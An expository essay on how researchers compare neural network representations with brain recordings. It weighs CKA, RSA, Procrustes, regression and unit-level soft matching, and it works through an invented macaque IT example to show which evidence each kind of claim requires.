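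Cloos and colleagues trace this to the heavy weight CKA gives to dominant components. Suppose 90% of the variance lies along one component and 10% along another, and we replace the weaker one with noise of equal variance. By their approximation, CKA falls only to 0.99, while an angular version of Procrustes similarity falls to 0.71. The animal's task may nevertheless depend on the weaker component.

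This experiment shows that data can reach a high CKA without containing the task's variables, but not how often this happens. Gradient descent produced these data by optimizing the score directly, whereas a trained network has to solve a task and is less likely to lose the task's variables. Still, the result shows that a CKA of 0.9 does not prove that a model contains the information a brain area uses. A decoding test on the model's activations checks for that information directly and takes little compute.

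### Which scores track behavior

If two networks behave alike, a useful measure should also find their internal responses alike. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, checked this for 19 vision models on 20 image sets. They compared every pair of models internally and by the classifications they produced, then correlated the two sets of similarities:

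| Measure | Correlation with behavioral similarity |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity (regression) | 0.30 |
| Canonical correlation analysis | 0.22 |

The measures that keep the overall geometry did best. This is the strongest empirical argument for using them, but it has two weaknesses. First, the "behavior" came from linear classifiers trained on the models' activations, so it measured what a linear reader can extract, and we would expect CKA to do well on it given the derivation by Harvey and colleagues. Second, the set included untrained versions of four networks, which differ from trained ones in both geometry and behavior, so a measure that only separated trained from untrained models would get a good correlation. Procrustes similarity and CKA might do less well among models that all perform well, which matters because recent claims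 about brains mostly concern such models.

### The case for geometry

Researchers who use RSA and CKA ignore individual units deliberately. Two people see the same objects even though their neurons don't match one to one. A downstream area can also adjust its synapses to any rotation of its input, so a rotation doesn't change what that area could learn to read. In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, Alex Williams argues that geometric and predictive scores measure different things. A high regression score means that one system contains the information needed to reconstruct the other, while a high geometric score means that the two organize information the same way. Williams recommends reporting several measures because no single number can summarize how alike two brains are.

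A more ambitious defense is that when geometry matches, the units may match too. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) start from the idea that hard tasks have fewer solutions than easy ones, so networks that solve a hard task should resemble one another. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map (plus a constant) turns one into the other, and strongly aligned if individual units match except for scale.

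Their first theorem derives strong alignment from weak alignment. A ReLU unit passes on a positive input and outputs zero otherwise, so its response bends where the input crosses zero. Suppose one network applies ReLUs to the inputs $z_1$ and $z_2$, and another applies them to $z_1+z_2$ and $z_1-z_2$. Before the ReLUs, each pair is a linear mixture of the other. Afterwards the bends lie along different lines, and no linear map can move them. Two networks that are linearly related on both sides of the nonlinearity must therefore have units that bend in the same places. If a layer has $d$ units and the task cannot be solved with fewer than $m$ active bends in that layer, then

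$$\text{share of matched units} \ge \frac{m}{d} .$$

Another theorem shows that if two networks agree at their final layer and neither has redundant units, their units at earlier layers match too, except for a set of networks with probability zero. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that some convergence between brains and networks is probably inevitable, and that the field's search for the right similarity measure is "a bit moot".

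It isn't known whether brains and trained networks meet the assumptions of the proofs. The theory requires networks without redundancy, but Nanda and colleagues found layers in which a random tenth of the units supported nearly full accuracy on some tasks. Yamins and Nayebi reply that having many parameters doesn't make a layer's units redundant, and that $m/d$ may be moderate or high in practice. Nobody has measured this ratio. Training might also favor the exceptional networks that the theorem excludes. The versions of the theorems for approximate agreement contain constants that nobody has yet calculated, so we can't use them to convert a model-brain score of 0.40 into a number of matched units.

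The theory also supports RSA and CKA less than its conclusion suggests. Two networks can have the same kinds of units in different numbers, and both scores depend on the numbers. In the four-picture example, a population with one A, one B and nine copies of C has a CKA of only 0.71 with the original three units, although regression predicts either population perfectly from the other. Yamins and Nayebi therefore split the geometry into a core that the task determines and a remainder that comes from copies and scaling, and propose removing the remainder before comparing systems. A recording that oversamples some kinds of neurons has the same effect as extra copies, so a low raw score might be due to which neurons were recorded rather than to the model.

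They also dispute the behavioral results of Bo and colleagues. They predict that among networks that all perform well, regression will track behavior better than RSA or CKA, because regression ignores copies. Repeating the analysis without the untrained networks would be a first test of this prediction.

### Patterns across brain regions

Data from recent models count against assuming that convergence has already happened. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with fMRI recordings from ten people watching three-second videos. V-JEPA 2, a video model trained without labels, had the highest overall scores, but for most brain regions several very different models were statistically about as good as the best one.

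They then scored each model layer against every visual region, not just the one it was supposed to match. The resulting list of scores is the layer's alignment pattern. A region in one person's brain also has an alignment pattern, obtained by comparing it with every region in another person's brain. V1, for example, should resemble V2 more than it resembles a region for faces. A layer that resembles all the regions equally is a poor model of V1, though it may be a good general-purpose predictor.

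The patterns were stable from person to person and distinct for each region. No model reproduced them as well as another person's brain did, and models with nearly equal scores for a region often had very different patterns. V-JEPA 2 models were no longer contenders for most regions once Höfling and colleagues required a matching pattern as well as a good score. Both requirements are necessary because the patterns are compared by correlation, which ignores their overall level, so a model with uniformly poor scores could still have the right pattern.

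This means that a high score for one region is weak evidence that a current model has converged on that region's solution. It doesn't refute contravariance theory, since nobody has shown that these models are free of redundancy or solve the same tasks as the brain. Comparing the model with the other regions also takes little extra work when the recording already covers them. But the pattern of scores across regions is made up of the same kind of scores, which are just as insensitive to individual units. Höfling and colleagues call for causal tests but don't run any.

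### An invented case

An invented example illustrates the remaining checks. A paper reports that a 2,000-unit layer of a vision network matches macaque IT cortex. The recording covers the responses of 150 neurons to 100 photographs from ten categories. The model-brain CKA is 0.40, the noise ceiling is 0.50, and a random 5% of the layer (100 units) still scores 0.38. The paper concludes that the network has learned IT's code and that a small core of units carries it.

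Start by writing down which correspondence the paper claims, because each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The layer can predict IT responses | Regression, scored on new images |
| The layer arranges these photographs as IT does | RSA or CKA close to the ceiling, corrected for bias |
| The layer makes the same distinctions as IT in general | The same result on broader and finer image sets, with decoding tests |
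| The layer's units have the roles of IT neurons | A measure that compares units, and interventions |

The reported numbers are relevant only to the claim about these photographs. The phrase "has found IT's code" suggests one of the last two claims, for which the paper has no evidence yet. Stating the claim can't show that it is false, but it helps prevent readers from treating a score as support for a claim that the score could not test.

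### Subset curves and bias

The next step is to plot the scores of random subsets against the number of units. In the invented case, 100 units reach 95% of the full score. Sampling theory predicts this for a layer with a sampling dimension of about 12, regardless of the target. It also predicts scores of about 0.27 for 10 units and 0.36 for 50. If the measured curve follows these values, there is no core of special units, because almost any other 100 would score about as well. In a layer twice as wide with the same geometry, 100 units would be 2.5% of the layer instead of 5%.

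The curve can rule out the idea that the score depends on thousands of units acting together, but it can't show whether the match with IT is good. The subsets of units must be random, because deliberate selection can change the score much more than random sampling does.

Comparing disjoint subsets then checks the curve without counting any unit as its own match. Two separate sets of 100 units from this layer should have a CKA of about 0.90. If they reach only 0.50, random subsets should score about 0.28 with the brain, and the reported 0.38 would suggest a lucky draw or an undisclosed selection. A CKA near 0.90 would show that the layer's geometry is spread over its units, but it is not evidence about IT. The same comparison between halves of the recorded neurons, with separate trials for each half, is more relevant to the claim because it shows whether 150 neurons give a stable estimate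 of the area's geometry.

With only 100 photographs, some of the 0.40 may also be an artifact. If the effective dimensions are 12 for the layer and 30 for the recording, shuffling the photographs would still leave a CKA of about 0.19. The correction for few stimuli and few neurons must be applied to both the score and the ceiling. If the corrected values are 0.30 for the model and 0.42 for the ceiling, the model reaches 71% of the ceiling instead of 80%. Correction can remove similarity that came from the size of the data set, but it can't make up for a recording that missed some kinds of neurons, or show what the remaining similarity consists of.

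### Broader and finer stimuli

The ten categories may account for most of the remaining 0.30. To find out, the researchers could show new photographs from many more categories and compare the photographs within each category. Suppose the corrected score stays near 0.30 on the broader set but falls to 0.08 within categories, where the ceiling is 0.35. The model then separates categories somewhat as IT does, but there is little evidence that it represents individual objects in the same way. If the ceiling within categories were only 0.10, the recording would be too noisy to tell whether it does.

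Natural images are a sensible default. In simulations by Han and colleagues, photographs and pictures of synthetic objects identified the correct network better than images of texture and noise, even for early layers. Photographs collected from the web worked as well as those the networks had trained on. But the texture set had only 135 images, while the others had at least 3,000. Using few images raises uncorrected CKA even for wrong models, so part of the difference may come from the number of images rather than their content.

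Avitan and Golan recommend choosing stimuli on which the candidate models disagree. Such stimuli distinguish the models better, but the resulting scores no longer describe performance on ordinary images, so a paper should report scores for both kinds of stimuli. No stimulus set can rule out differences between the model and the brain on untested images.

### Rivals, untrained networks and other animals

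A score means more beside the scores of other systems on the same data. Suppose the corrected CKAs with the IT recording are:

| System | CKA with the recording |
|---|---|
| The model | 0.30 |
| A rival with a different architecture | 0.29 |
| The model before training | 0.22 |
| IT of a second macaque, as recorded | 0.24 |
| IT of a second macaque, corrected for its own noise | 0.36 |

The untrained network already reaches 0.22, so training accounts for only 0.08 of the 0.30 score. This is unsurprising because, as Yamins and Nayebi note, untrained networks with good architectures often predict neural responses well above chance. The rival model scores 0.29, so we can't draw any conclusion about architecture unless a bootstrap over images shows that the 0.01 difference is reliable. Comparisons like these can rule out an explanation that applies only to the favored model, but a model nobody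 has tried might still be better.

The NeuroAI Turing Test is based on the comparison with other animals. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* proposes measuring the distance between every pair of animals and between the model and each animal. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets of distances and the model's distances are not systematically larger. Researchers can use any similarity measure, but each one makes a different test.

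A comparison between two animals has measurement noise on both sides, whereas a model's activations have none. In the invented table, the model scores 0.30 and the second animal scores 0.24. But if a perfect model of the second animal would score only 0.67 with that animal's recording, correcting for this noise raises the second animal's score to 0.36 (0.24 / 0.67), above the model's. Höfling and colleagues found that, on regression scores, the best models matched or exceeded the similarity between pairs of people. The standard was much higher when they compared each person with the average of the others, which is less noisy.

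The statistical part of the test is also easy to pass with few animals. Two macaques give one distance between animals and two between model and animal. With three values, a rank or permutation test can't give a p-value below 1/3, so even a poor model would pass. Failing to find a difference is evidence of similarity only if the study was large enough to find one. A better report would give the size of the difference and its uncertainty.

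Passing with enough animals would be a real achievement, because the model would then match an animal's IT as well as another animal's IT does, on this measure and these stimuli. According to *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, models already reach about 90% of the similarity between animals on common benchmarks for macaque IT and mouse visual cortex, but fall far short in the monkey's dorsomedial frontal cortex. The paper treats the near-saturated benchmarks as a reason to build harder ones.

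### Comparing individual units

If the claim concerns the roles of units, the study needs a measure that changes when those roles change. Soft matching pairs units across two systems by how well their responses correlate. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, define the score as

$$\max_{P}\ \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\operatorname{corr}(x_i, y_j) ,$$

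where $x_i$ and $y_j$ are the responses of single units. The weights $P_{ij}$ are at least zero, and they give every unit in a population an equal share. With populations of equal size, this finds the best one-to-one pairing. With unequal sizes, a unit can divide its share among several partners.

In the four-picture example, replacing units A and C with the two mixed units described earlier leaves CKA with the original population at 1 but lowers the soft-matching score to 0.78. Unlike Gromov-Wasserstein similarity, soft matching compares what the units respond to.

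A high score on new stimuli is good evidence that the two systems have similarly tuned units. A low score is harder to interpret, because two networks can represent the same features but mix them differently across units. If each unit in one network represents a single feature and each unit in the other mixes three equally, the matched correlations can't exceed $1/\sqrt3$, or about 0.58. Longon and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to represent 64 features with 8, 16 or 32 units. To undo the mixing, they then used sparse autoencoders, which re-express activity as a larger set of rarely active features. This raised the match for networks with 16 and 32 units and lowered it for those with 8, which shared few features.

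The result can also depend on which part of the model is tested. In a transformer, each block adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Yamins and Nayebi find a theoretical reason for the hidden units inside each block to match, but not for individual units of the residual stream. A study that tests only the residual stream could therefore miss a real match. Studies that use fMRI can't compare model units with single neurons.

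Suppose the invented layer has a soft-matching score of 0.20 with the IT neurons, the untrained network has 0.18, and the second macaque has 0.35. Unit matching then doesn't support the claim about roles. The layer may still contain IT's features in mixed form, so a reasonable next step would be to repeat the test after applying a sparse autoencoder.

### Intervening on units

All the checks so far compare responses, but similar responses can have different causes. Interventions test how the units contribute to behavior. Researchers could silence the model units that best match a group of IT neurons, such as those that respond most to faces, and measure which classifications get worse. They could then inactivate those neurons in a monkey and see whether its errors change in the same way. They need to predict the specific errors before the experiment, because damage to almost any part of either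 system will lower performance somewhat.

Silencing the random 5% of units from the subset test would be a poor experiment because the layer is so redundant that the remaining 95% would probably classify nearly as well. A small effect would therefore not show that the silenced units normally do nothing. A suitable control would silence the same number of units, with the same response strength but different tuning.

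If the monkey's errors don't match the prediction, the claim about roles is wrong for those units, no matter how high the CKA is. If they do match, the claim has passed a test it could have failed, although another mechanism might produce the same errors. When researchers can't inactivate neurons, as in most human studies, the claim about roles should remain a hypothesis.

The invented results so far would support this claim: "For photographs from several categories, the layer's representational similarity to our IT recording reaches about 70% of the noise ceiling, an untrained network's reaches about half the ceiling, and the similarity mostly concerns differences between categories." They would not support the paper's remark about a small core of units, which would have to be removed.
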